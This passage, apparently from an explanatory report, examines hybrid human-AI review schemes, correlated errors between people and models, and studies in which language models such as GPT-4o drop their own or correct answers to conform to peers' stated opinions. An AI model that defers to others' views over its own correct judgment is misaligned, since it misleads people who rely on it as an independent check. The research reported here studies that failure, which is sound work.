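The results also depend on who the second person is. In the five studies where the same people judged with and without advice, when someone from the most accurate third settled disagreements, the least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with ordinary advice. They did about one point worse if the second person was also from the least accurate third. An office could therefore reserve senior reviewers for disagreements, as long as it does not tell them what the junior reviewer decided.

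### Why independent people share the AI's errors

The second person in the tree was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the two rates would be equal. The face-matching participants showed the same pattern before seeing any advice. They got 10.6% of the pairs wrong when the program was right about them, and 25.6% when it was wrong.

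Keeping people apart does not prevent these shared errors, because the same feature of a case can lead a person and a program to the same wrong answer, as the resemblance does in the police lineup example. People also learn from similar examples and use similar rules of thumb, and an AI trained on past human decisions may learn the same mistakes.

Berger and colleagues model such shared errors by assuming that the AI and the second person each match the first person's answer with some fixed probability and otherwise judge independently. The matching represents whatever makes the same cases hard for everyone, not actual copying. The table applies their formulas to people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time.

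| | Independent errors | Matching probability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-person majority | 78.4% | 74.1% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 77.1% |

With shared errors, the tree still beats the three-person majority but no longer beats the AI. In six real datasets, the researchers found that the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the majority and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In such cases, the tree is preferable to full automation only for reasons other than average accuracy, such as keeping a person accountable.

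A second AI may be a poorer check than a person. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a language model 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated errors, while the correlation between the errors of two models from different companies was 0.60. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the model would have been right about 78% of the time, because each was sometimes right when the other was wrong.

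*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models made positively correlated errors in forecasting. Telling the models to correct for human mistakes, argue against the obvious answer or use different information did not reliably reduce the correlation. Giving the person and the model different evidence seems more promising. For example, a reviewer who telephones a claimant's employer may catch an error that neither the program nor a second reading of the file would reveal.

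### When the AI knows what the group thinks

The tree also requires the AI to judge without knowing what people have decided. A scoring program that reads only the file easily meets this requirement, but someone who consults a chatbot may tell it the office's opinion first. Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Has the Final Say?*, tested how being told others' opinions affects GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model compared two applicants for a long-haul pilot job and named the more suitable one. The researchers then told it what one or eight simulated partners preferred, and it made a final choice.

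When eight partners disagreed with it, GPT-4o changed its choice in 1,134 of 1,135 runs. When one partner disagreed, it changed its choice in 469 of 1,167 runs, or 40.2%. It almost never changed its choice when the partners agreed or when it was given no other opinions. Without other opinions, the model chose one of the four applicants over each of the others at least 99% of the time, so indifference between the applicants can't explain the changes.

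The hiring task had no correct answer, so these changes were not necessarily mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 publicly downloadable models on questions with known answers. When four supposed peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71.0% on a test of factual recall. Instructions that made models resist wrong peers also made them reject correct ones, much as remedies for overreliance can increase underreliance in people. Asking the models to reason before answering helped them both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves.

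What models are told about their peers can also matter. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label and 17.4% of the time when they were labelled as AIs. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate for unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. All three studies used older or smaller models, so their rates may not apply to the strongest ones available in late 2026.

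Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend getting the model's judgment before showing it any human opinions. The tree shows how doing the reverse could reduce accuracy. Suppose the AI in the earlier example is shown the first reviewer's answer and switches to it in 40.2% of their disagreements. The office would then call a second reviewer in about 23% of cases instead of 38%, and accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 77.5%. If the AI always switched, accuracy would fall to the first reviewer's 70%, and the records would show a person and an AI agreeing on every claim.
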